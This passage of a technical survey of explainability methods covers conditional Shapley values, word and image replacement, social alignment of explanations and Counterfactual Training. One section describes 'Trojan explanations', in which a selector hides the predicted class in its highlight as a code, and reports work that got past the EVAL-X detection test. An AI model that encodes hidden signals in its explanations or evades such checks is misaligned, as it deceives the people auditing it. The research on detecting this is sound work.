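Frye and colleagues tried both the surrogate and the generative approach. On the drug survey, where they could get the conditional averages by counting, the surrogate's squared error was 0.0441. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436, which is above zero because knowing only some of a row's values does not determine the model's output. The error was 0.0536 for the generative approach and 0.0634 for independent draws. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, but an analyst has to train a new one for every model, whereas one generative model works for any number of models trained on the same data.

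Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid most of the training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows immediately, so it can act as a separate surrogate for every subset of features. The table shows the squared error (lower is better) on three of their datasets.

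| Data | Features | Independent draws | Best earlier method | Best version of TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

The abalone measurements are lengths and weights that rise and fall together, and independent draws are about eight times worse on them than any good estimate. TabPFN also cut the time from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes, though on different hardware. On the wine data, TabPFN was only a little better than independent draws. The model being explained there was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and a surrogate made of trees did much better. An analyst who picks the wrong estimator can therefore lose most of the benefit of conditional values.

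Computation time remains a problem with more features. A census dataset with 14 features has 16,384 feature subsets, and TabPFN took about three days to explain predictions for 162 people, compared with 35 days for a slightly more accurate method. Sampling some of the subsets would be faster but would add error. The error is also hard to detect from the result. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that the software package shapr gives conditional values without confidence intervals that are proven reliable, and provides such intervals for a feature's importance across a dataset.

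### Replacing words

In text, a language model can propose plausible replacements for a token. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example in which a classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important.

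Their method hides the comma and has BERT estimate how likely each word or punctuation mark $w$ is to stand in its place. It then averages the classifier's outputs with those weights:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid w, x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without item $i$. The score is the drop in log odds from the original sentence to this average. Putting "not" in the gap lowers the positive probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a weight of only 0.002, so it moves the average by about a thousandth.

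On film reviews, words that human annotators had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 when BERT supplied the replacements, against 0.175 when the padding token replaced them. This makes the explanations more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Their method did slightly better than the alternatives (0.497 against 0.528 for padding, where lower is better), but BERT supplied the replacements in this test too, which may have favoured their method.

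The language model's errors affect the scores. With standard BERT, the word "movie" in one review had a score of 0.631. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT briefly on film reviews, the score fell to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. They see this as an improvement because the adapted BERT better predicts which words occur in reviews, but it also means that about half the original score came from the choice of language model.

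Lu (2025) objects in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* that a plausible replacement can influence the output as much as the word it replaces. A classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the contribution of "plot", a conditional method might compare "plot is fun but brief" (negative probability 0.03) with "practice is fun but brief" (0.51). The word "plot" then seems to count strongly against the negative label, mostly because "practice" pushes the classifier toward it. Averaging over more samples reduces the problem but takes more computation.

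More samples do not help when the context makes the word's sentiment predictable. If nearly every plausible replacement for "awful" is also negative, "awful" gets a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. A defender of the conditional approach can consistently reply that the word added little information given the rest of the sentence, but that does not show which words the classifier used.

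The amount of computation is a further obstacle. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and the classifier has to run once for each one at every position. Kim and colleagues skip unlikely entries, which leaves an average of 791 per position and hardly changes the scores, but a 20-word sentence still takes almost 16,000 runs.

### Painting over parts of an image

For images, an in-painting model can fill the gap with content that matches the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show why this may be useful. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a score of 0.832 for the correct class, but the score fell to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car in place. The classifier also put about a fifth of 100,000 copies that LIME had partly greyed out, made from 200 photographs,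 into just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

They added an in-painter to LIME and two other methods, one of which slides a grey patch across the picture, like the black square in the tumour example. When the grey patch was entirely outside the object, the classifier's score still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when the patch was in-painted. In-painting also made LIME's heat maps vary less from one random set of copies to the next. Accuracy improved less, with the share of images in which LIME failed to locate the object falling from 28.05% to 26.55%.

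Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built a method, FIDO, around in-painting. It looks for the smallest region that keeps the classifier confident when the in-painter invents everything else. Each test image has the form

$$z \odot x + (1-z) \odot \hat{x},$$

where $z$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\hat{x}$ is the in-painter's proposal given the kept pixels. The method starts with a 50% chance of keeping each pixel, then adjusts these chances over 300 rounds to raise the classifier's score while keeping the region small. The final chances are the saliency map. In-painting produced more compact maps than grey, blurred or random filling. The maps were worse at locating whole objects, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their concentration on small, informative parts.

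The two groups used the same in-painter but disagreed about how to use it. Chang and colleagues prefer to keep the important region and repaint the rest. They suspect that searching for pixels to delete is too easy, since almost any odd change can push an image towards one of the 999 wrong classes. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer deletion because the in-painter had learned to fill holes in scenes and could not invent a whole background. When they gave it only a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. Their deletion method located objects with an error of 24.03%, compared with 27.9% for FIDO, but the in-painter contributed little to this improvement, since the same method with blurring reached 24.4%.

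Chang and colleagues accept that the in-painter's quality limits the quality of the explanation, and they expected better generative models to raise that limit. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, so the feathers and beaks would probably be less of a problem now. FIDO took about a minute per image on one graphics processor. LIME's default 1,000 copies would take over three minutes at 0.2 seconds per in-painted picture.

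Improving the in-painter does not resolve every objection. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize methods that rely on outside generative models for neglecting the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. They instead work with changes in the classifier's internal features and translate those changes into images. An in-painter can also restore the evidence that the analyst meant to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, the in-painter completed the car. The more convincingly it does this, the less the score falls and the less important that part appears. A reader of the heat map could easily conclude that the classifier had ignored it.

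## The view that an explanation must mean what its reader takes it to mean

A reader who concludes that the classifier ignored part of the freight car is wrong, even though the heat map's scores are correct. On the social-alignment view, an explanation fails if it leaves its readers with a false belief about the model, even if every number is accurate.

### Causes and intentions

The theory comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which borrows from social science a distinction between two parts of explaining behaviour. Causal attribution traces the events that led to an action. Social attribution adds an intention, as when someone says that a woman drank water because she was thirsty. People attribute intentions freely. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants saw emotions and purposes in moving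 geometric shapes. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine may say that the system believes all doctors are men.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it gives accurate causal information about how the model reached its decision. It has aligned faithfulness if the model and the explanation method also behave as readers' social attribution leads them to expect. They consider faithfulness alone an incomplete requirement. What readers expect depends on the task and on why they want the explanation, so an explanation can be aligned for one use but not another.

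Aligned faithfulness differs from plausibility. Readers want to understand a decision that may be wrong, and a system designed to persuade them that the decision is right works against that aim. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this distinction to the one between an innocent mistake and a lie.

### Highlights that hide the decision

Their main example is a kind of language model designed to explain itself. A select-predict model has two parts. The selector $m_s$ reads the text $x$ and returns a mask $h$, a string of ones and zeros that marks which words to keep. The predictor $m_p$ receives only those words and chooses a class:

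$$h = m_s(x), \qquad \hat{y} = m_p(h \odot x).$$

The kept words, called the highlight, serve as the explanation. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

If training rewards the selector and the predictor jointly for correct answers, the selector can itself learn to classify the text and pass the result on in code, for instance by highlighting the beginning of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. It could also highlight commas for one class and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. A reader will still assume that the predictor reached its answer from the meaning of the highlighted words.

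To test whether masks contain such information, they trained a separate network to predict each model's decisions from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives this network's accuracy in percent on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and news articles on four topics (AG News).

| How the model was trained | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
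| Both parts together, 2016 method | 59.7 | 69.1 | 41.4 |
| Both parts together, 2019 method | 62.8 | no result | 42.4 |
| One part after the other (FRESH) | 52.2 | 54.2 | 35.4 |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this shows only that nothing prevented a predictor from using the mask as a code, not that any predictor did so. If the verdict in negative reviews tends to come in the last sentence, a selector that only picks out relevant words will highlight the end of negative reviews more often. The mask will then predict the class even if the predictor relies entirely on the words. At 59.7% accuracy, the network also gets about four in ten decisions wrong, so either the mask reveals little about the class or the network missed a subtler code.

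A second experiment used only the highlight's length and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. On IMDB, these features predicted the 2016 model's decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when computed over the full text. The selection made the features more informative, though this could have an innocent cause too.

Later work confirmed that the problem is hard to rule out. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) also showed that selectors can learn to encode predictions, and it proposed a test called EVAL-X, in which a separate model, trained on inputs with random features removed, makes predictions from the highlights. Because this model never trains on the selector's own highlights, it cannot learn the selector's code. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) evaded the test by highlighting words that correlate with the label being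 encoded. These highlights used only the predicted labels of the model they supposedly explained, yet on film reviews EVAL-X failed to detect them at lengths from 10 to 100 tokens.

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has learned from human highlights that people avoid marking such words. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The reader would think the model had innocently overreacted to "disappointed", even though the highlight accurately shows what the predictor received.

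### What a highlight can promise

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a highlight might convey about the marked text. Readers expect different groups of these claims to hold depending on whether they take the highlight for a summary or for supporting evidence.

| Claim | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It supports the decision | | yes |
| 2. The model chose it after deciding | | yes |
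| 3. It is enough to reach the decision | yes | yes |
| 4. The choice of text did not depend on the decision | yes | |
| 5. The model chose it before deciding | yes | |
| 6. It contains everything that informed the decision | yes | |
| 7. The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor | | |
| 8. It explains nothing | | |

Few readers would expect the last two claims, which describe the failures above. A select-predict model cannot guarantee any of the first six. Officially, it selects before it predicts, which conflicts with claims 1 and 2. If the selector has in effect already classified the text, claims 3 to 6 fail as well. A selector with no access to the task could produce true summaries, but no model at the time worked that way.

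Their remedy, predict-select-verify, changes the order:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer.
2. The selector proposes a highlight.
3. The predictor reads the highlight alone, and the highlight counts only if the answer stays the same.

The selector can no longer influence the decision because the predictor has already made it. The procedure also does not reduce accuracy, whereas the 2016 select-predict method made about 23% more errors on SST-2 than a comparable model that read everything. The procedure guarantees claims 1 to 3 but not claim 6. In the Iran example, "disappointed" could still pass the check without the reader learning about "Iran".

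Many highlights can pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg look for one that explains why the model chose one class over another. Their model misclassified a news story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified the story as business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the class to science and technology. An editor could use this to find the cause of the mistake.

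The check in the third step is a removal test, so its result depends on how the predictor handles fragments. Jacovi and Goldberg prepared for this by using BERT, which is pretrained on text with hidden words, and by including randomly highlighted texts in the fine-tuning. With an ordinary classifier, a fragment might pass only because the classifier responds oddly to incomplete text.

### The argument from seeds and priors

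Hase and colleagues extended the idea of social alignment to explanations that remove features. They first conceded much to the view that any response of the model is fair evidence. Other researchers had objected that when performance drops after a removal, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues replied that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because the analyst replaced some features and the output changed. In their view, asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

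Their own argument has four premises:

1. An explanation is socially misaligned if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another.
2. People expect a feature attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.
3. They do not expect it to depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Nor do they expect it to depend on the model prior, roughly the tendencies that come from the designer's choices instead of the data.
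4. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the seed and the prior largely determine the output, because the model had no data there to learn from.

Attributions computed from such inputs are therefore socially misaligned to the extent that the seed and the prior influence them. The same is true of Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness, which use the same kind of inputs.

The clearest case is their one-word sentiment classifier, which never met the MASK token in fine-tuning. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Finding Feature Importance*, the slides for a talk on this work, use the words "good" and "gross". Let $m$ be the probability of "positive" that the model gives to MASK, and suppose for illustration that it gives each of the two words its correct label with a probability of 0.95. The importance of each word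 is then the drop in confidence when MASK replaces it:

$$\text{good: } 0.95 - m, \qquad \text{gross: } 0.95 - (1 - m) = m - 0.05.$$

| Output for MASK ($m$) | Importance of "good" | Importance of "gross" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two scores always add up to 0.90, and $m$ determines the split. Three training runs with different seeds could label every word in the dictionary identically and still produce these three rows. Someone who saw only the first row would think that the model relies heavily on "good" and hardly on "gross", although it labels both with equal confidence.

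If the training data had paired MASK with the labels of the words it replaced, $m$ would instead have moved towards the share of positive words. In a balanced dictionary that share is one half, so the two words would have received equal scores. Hase and colleagues base their remedy, Counterfactual Training, on this idea.

### Testing the premises

The fourth premise is a matter of degree. As Hase and colleagues note, seeds and settings affect a network's outputs on familiar inputs too. BERT was also pretrained on many inputs in which MASK stood in for a hidden word, so its output for MASK doesn't depend only on the seed. A reader who counts pretraining as part of what the model learned will see less of a problem in the example. This is compatible with the conclusion, which is only that explanations are misaligned to the extent that these factors influence them.

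Whether the third premise holds depends on what the reader wants to know. In the bank example, where salary and taxable income are identical in every record, the random seed may well determine which of the two the model uses. An auditor who asks which entry the model uses wants the answer even if the seed determined it. The seed's influence is a problem only for a reader who wants to know what the model learned from the data. So the argument shows that scores from unrealistic inputs measure something other than what many readers probably want to know, but it does not refute the use of such inputs in general.

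That "probably" is the weak point, because the second and third premises are factual claims about people. Hase and colleagues use "people" to mean the typical person who has heard the standard description, that these methods identify features "important" to a decision. They accept that different groups may read explanations differently, but they present no survey of what anyone expects. Jacovi and Goldberg did not ask readers either; they worked out their eight claims by reasoning about what a highlight could mean.

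### What readers actually infer

Some experiments have since measured how people read attributions. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with words shaded to indicate importance. For one word in each sentence, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The shading was random so the researchers could separate its effect from the effects of the words.

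The ratings only partly followed the shading. Participants rated short words as less important, perhaps because the coloured area was smaller, and rated words as more important in short sentences or when the sentiment was strong. Bar charts removed the effect of word length. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the shading of adjacent words also changes how important a word seems. Readers can therefore misjudge the importance of words even when the scores are perfectly faithful.

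Readers also draw conclusions that the scores cannot support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell from a chart of SHAP values which features had mattered most. But four also took a feature's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change it. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and should be raised. The chart does not show this, since a feature can lower the score because its value is too high.

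These studies support the general worry that explanations convey something other than what their designers intended. None of them tested whether people expect the scores to depend on a random seed or on the model's reaction to a MASK token, so those specific premises remain untested. The studies also found many expectations that no set of importance scores could meet, which is a difficulty for the whole view. If an explanation had to be true under every reading that people give it, hardly any would qualify, so some expectations have to be corrected instead of satisfied.

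### Correcting expectations with labels

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which gives the evidence a meaning. They argue that aligned faithfulness applies only to the interpretation. In the tumour example, the corner's score of 0.60 is sound evidence that a black square there lowers the output by 0.60. The mistake is to interpret the score as showing that the corner contains signs of a tumour. Attaching the right interpretation to the score would therefore seem enough to correct the explanation.

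*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider of an explanation run extra checks on the model and attach a card stating which conclusions are valid. In one example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease. A plot of SHAP values that rise with age suggests that a patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But for one patient, raising only the age lowers the prediction, because the SHAP values of other features change too. The card adds two lines to the plot, marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction among similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as a guide to the prediction.

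The cards make the provider, not the user, responsible for stating an explanation's limits. Günther and colleagues think the cards could help companies meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, but leave testing them with users to future work.

The best available evidence on whether such labels work comes from the second part of the study by Xuan and colleagues, an online experiment with 316 people. Half of them saw SHAP charts. Some of the test questions could not be answered from the chart, so the correct response to them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants in three groups of just over 50 people each recognised such questions, and how well they answered the questions the chart did cover.

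| What participants had before the test | Recognised unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chart and a brief note on what it communicates | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| A chatbot that explained why the chart could not answer a question | 49.7% | 79.2% |
| The same chatbot, which also supplied a more suitable explanation | 65.7% | 80.4% |

People who saw a short written label, which most software could easily add, were still wrong about unanswerable questions more than 70% of the time. The chatbot helped considerably, but its users had to ask it at least ten questions before the test. Even the best group missed about a third of the unanswerable questions. The limits at issue were also easier to understand than the role of a MASK token.

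Another shortcoming of labels is that even a well-worded one can warn readers about a score without explaining the model's behavior. An honest label for the "good" and "gross" scores would state that they depend on the model's output for a token absent from its fine-tuning data, and that another training run might reverse them. A reader who understood this would avoid a mistake by disregarding the scores, but still would not know which words the model treats as evidence. Changing the model or the replacement function, where possible, is therefore the better remedy for this problem. Labels are still useful for the many other misreadings, and for models that nobody can retrain.

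### Attributions built into the model

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, use "aligned" in a stricter and more technical sense. An explanation is aligned if the model constructs its prediction directly from it:

$$\hat{y} = g\bigl(\hat{\pi}(x), z\bigr).$$

Here $\hat{\pi}(x)$ are attributions the model itself computes, $z$ are features a person can interpret, and $g$ is a simple function such as a weighted sum. By this definition, LIME and SHAP cannot give aligned explanations of an ordinary network, because the network computes no such attributions for them to recover.

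Their own design, called PiNets, uses a neural network to choose a separate set of coefficients for each input, then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{a} + \sum_i \hat{\pi}_i(x)\, z_i,$$

where $\hat{a}$ is a constant. For an image, $z_i$ can be the value of a pixel and $\hat{\pi}_i(x)$ its brightness on the heat map. Producing the map requires no removal and therefore no unfamiliar inputs, though training takes about twice as long as for a comparable ordinary network.

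An explanation can be aligned in this sense without being meaningful. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether a picture of simple shapes contained a triangle. One version, whose final layers ignored the image's layout, was highly accurate, but its heat maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. The network had apparently detected the triangle in its earlier layers and then spread its answer over arbitrary pixels. When the final layers preserved spatial structure, the heat maps did pick out the triangles.

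Even a sensible-looking map can mislead, because each coefficient may depend on the whole image. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a picture of a cat beside a litter box. The network could predict "cat" from the litter box and then place all the large coefficients on the cat. The prediction would be an exact sum of the highlighted pixels, but a reader would be wrong to think that the litter box played no part. The selector that reacted to "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed" misled its readers in the same way. To catch such cases, Lobet and Chiaromonte multiply the image by its own heat map, which dims everything the map marks as unimportant, and run the network again to see whether the explanation and the prediction change. This is a removal test, so the dimmed image may be as unfamiliar to the network as one with a black square.

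## The view that models should be trained on inputs with missing features

A dimmed or partly blacked-out image is unfamiliar to a network only because its training contained no such images. On this view, developers should train models on many inputs with missing features instead of looking for a better way to fill in those features. A model trained this way responds to such inputs based on what it learned from data. Hase and colleagues proposed this method, which they called Counterfactual Training, as their remedy for explanations that depend on the random seed.

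### The algorithm

For a text classifier, each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of texts with their labels.
2. Copy each text, and pick at random whether the copy will keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
3. Keep that many tokens, chosen at random, and remove the rest with the replacement function that the explanations will use later.
4. Give each copy the same label as its original.
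5. Update the model on the originals and the copies together.

The copies are random fragments, unlike the fragments selected by an explanation method. Matching the two exactly would require running an explanation method on every training example, which could multiply the number of model runs by 1,000. Hase and colleagues tried a version that needed fewer model runs because it used real explanations only in the last round of training. The explanations kept changing as the model changed, and the resulting models sometimes scored like ordinary models, which suggested they had become less robust to missing tokens than models trained on random fragments.

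Step 4 can produce labels that look wrong. For example, a copy of "not a good film" that keeps only the word "good" is still labeled negative. Training on these labels teaches the model how much it can infer from a fragment.

### Why the labels can stay the same

Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its label and $M$ the set of positions that the copy keeps. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Consider all the copies that keep the positions $S$ and show the same fragment $x_S$ there. The model cannot tell them apart, so it must give them all the same probabilities $q$. Its average loss on them is

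$$-\sum_y p_y \log q_y = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y + \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}, \qquad p_y = P(Y=y \mid X_S = x_S, M = S).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the best possible output is $p$. Because the algorithm chose $M$ without looking at the text or the label, knowing which positions it kept says nothing more about the label, and the condition $M = S$ drops out:

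$$q^*_y = P(Y = y \mid X_S = x_S).$$

An ideal model trained on texts with missing words outputs the probability of each label given the remaining words. Suppose only "good" remains, and 80% of the training texts with "good" in that position are positive. The masked copies of the negative texts then lower the model's output for the positive label from 1 to 0.8. For an ideal predictor, this probability is also the average that conditional Shapley values need, and the model provides it without a separate generative model or surrogate.

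The algorithm must choose tokens at random. If it removed the endings of negative reviews more often than those of positive ones, the model would learn to predict the label from which tokens are missing, just as a predictor can learn to infer the label from which features a selector picks. The tokens in a real explanation can reveal the prediction in the same way, which is another reason to train on random fragments.

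The result describes an ideal model with unlimited data. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible fragments, and training includes few of them. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, tested how close a real network comes to this ideal, using an artificial language whose correct answers are easy to calculate. Each string has 17 random zeros and ones, then an equals sign, then whichever digit was more common. If the only visible digit is a 1, the probability that the string ends in 1 is 0.60. It rises to 0.79 if three 1s are visible, and to 1 if nine are. Two networks predicted the last digit equally well from complete strings. When shown random parts of the strings, the network trained in the ordinary way was far too confident, while the one trained with missing tokens came close to the correct probabilities.

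### Five ways to remove a word

To compare replacement functions, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and its close relative RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two tasks. The tasks were SST-2, the film-review sentences, and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each of five replacement functions and recorded how much accuracy fell. Each function removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the function.

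For ordinary models, the two best methods were blocking attention to the removed positions and inserting MASK. With RoBERTa on SNLI, the better of the two kept accuracy up to 5.48 points higher than the third-best method. With BERT on SST-2, setting word vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than inserting MASK. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

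That last result conflicts with the expectation that plausible text is the most familiar to the model, but the comparison was not quite fair. Accuracy is only a proxy for familiarity. A plausible replacement can change a sentence's meaning, so a model can classify the new sentence correctly and still be marked wrong. To save computation, Hase and colleagues also used only one random selection of tokens per text for this method, while they took a majority vote over ten for the others.

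They then applied Counterfactual Training to BERT on SNLI, using every replacement function except the language model, which was too slow. Accuracy on the reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement function made almost no difference, though with 80% of tokens removed, accuracy was still 2.23 points higher with blocked attention than with zero vectors. Some gain was to be expected because the test used random fragments like those in training. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.46 points, on questions about medical trials, while accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER rose by 0.06 points.

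### Why the scores got worse

Most of the explanations' scores got worse with Counterfactual Training, although it might be expected to improve them too. The table shows the scores, in percentage points, for random search, which tries about 1,000 random selections of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary BERT | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary BERT | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
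|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

SNLI examples average about 25 words, and the smallest fragments in the Sufficiency score have only about two. Yet random search found fragments that made ordinary BERT more confident, on average, than the complete text did. Hase and colleagues explain that fragments pushing a model's confidence to 1 or 0 are easier to find when fragments are unfamiliar to the model. A model that has learned how much each fragment reveals should be that confident only when the fragment nearly determines the label, so the score of 15.38 is more believable than −1.54, even though it is worse.

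The drop in Comprehensiveness may have a second cause. A model trained on incomplete inputs learns to use whatever evidence is left, so removing the most important features affects its predictions less. The fall from 55.78 to 31.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, could therefore reflect a real change in how the model works as well as inflated earlier scores, and the experiment can't separate the two. SNLI is also an extreme case for Sufficiency, which changed by less than 5 points on every other dataset.

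Counterfactual Training worsened explanation methods' scores by different amounts and changed their order, so older rankings based on ordinary models are doubtful. On SNLI with ordinary models, Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always determine the prediction, had a better Sufficiency than LIME (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better). With Counterfactual Training, it had a worse one (30.96 against 27.08). Hase and colleagues also warn against preferring ordinary models for their better explanation scores, since part of that advantage comes from accidental behaviour on strange inputs.

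The method was meant to make explanations depend less on the random seed, but these experiments do not directly test whether it does. Hase and colleagues measured explanation scores and accuracy on fragments, and left measuring the seed's remaining effect on explanations to later work. The derivation suggests that the seed should matter less, because the data now determine a correct answer for each fragment.

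### Searching for the best fragment

If the scores are trustworthy, it makes sense to search directly for the explanation that scores best. Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random selections of tokens. From each one, it repeatedly swaps a kept token for a removed one and accepts the change only if the score improves. The ten searches share a record of the selections already tried, so the model never evaluates the same selection twice. After about 1,000 evaluations in total, the best selection becomes the explanation.

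Parallel Local Search was the only method to beat random search consistently, by up to 7.6 points of Sufficiency and 17 points of Comprehensiveness. Random search had better Sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons when both used the same number of model runs. On film-review sentences short enough to check every selection, Parallel Local Search found the best one for Sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best Comprehensiveness.

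The method has an obvious advantage in these comparisons because it optimises the score they use. But a high score may not mean a good explanation. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues in which a model decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. The model counts all the digits, but a search for the shortest sufficient fragment would return a single 8. Hase and colleagues blame the goal rather than the search, and reply that anyone who wants to find every digit the model uses should define "uses" and search for digits that meet the definition. This is fair, but it also means that an explanation can get a perfect Sufficiency score while omitting most of what the model did.

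### Explaining each word that a model writes

Language models that generate text make a new prediction after every word, so each word needs its own explanation. Vafa and colleagues define the explanation of a word $y_t$ as the smallest set of earlier words that is enough for the model to predict it:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y} f(y \mid y_S) = y_t.$$

Checking every set of words is impractical, so their method, greedy rationalization, starts with no words and repeatedly adds the earlier word that most raises the probability of $y_t$, until $y_t$ becomes the model's top prediction. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 could predict "constitutionality" from just "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", without other words such as "on Tuesday".

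An ordinary GPT-2 handles text with missing words badly. If the only word it can see is "the", at any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with random words missing from the context, which Hase and colleagues describe as equivalent to Counterfactual Training with blocked attention. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of words kept, because picking uniformly from all possible subsets would nearly always keep about half. The fine-tuning ran on a single graphics processor, even for the large version of GPT-2, and did not worsen predictions from complete text.

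They tested the explanations with prompts such as a story about landing in Japan, in which the model has to supply "Tokyo" after an irrelevant sentence about a dream. Greedy rationalization needed 7.1 words on average, compared with 14.5 for the best alternative. It avoided the irrelevant sentence in 43% of its explanations, while the other methods did so in at most 13%. Its explanations also overlapped more with those of human annotators on 107 narrative passages. Like Parallel Local Search, the method benefits from being tested on what it optimises. When each method was limited to five words per narrative passage, a ranking based on the model's attention weights matched the annotators' choices more closely than greedy rationalization did.

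### Masks that an explanation chooses

A model trained on inputs with random gaps may not handle the gaps that an explanation makes, because a method that removes the most important words first produces fragments that random removal rarely does. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) tested this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking a random 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. RoBERTa's pretraining includes the MASK token, but only at low rates, and ordinary fine-tuning can erase what the model learned about it.

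Training with masked inputs did not reduce accuracy on complete texts in any of the 16 datasets. However, it took about twice as long, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models trained with masked inputs did, but the ordinary models did worse.

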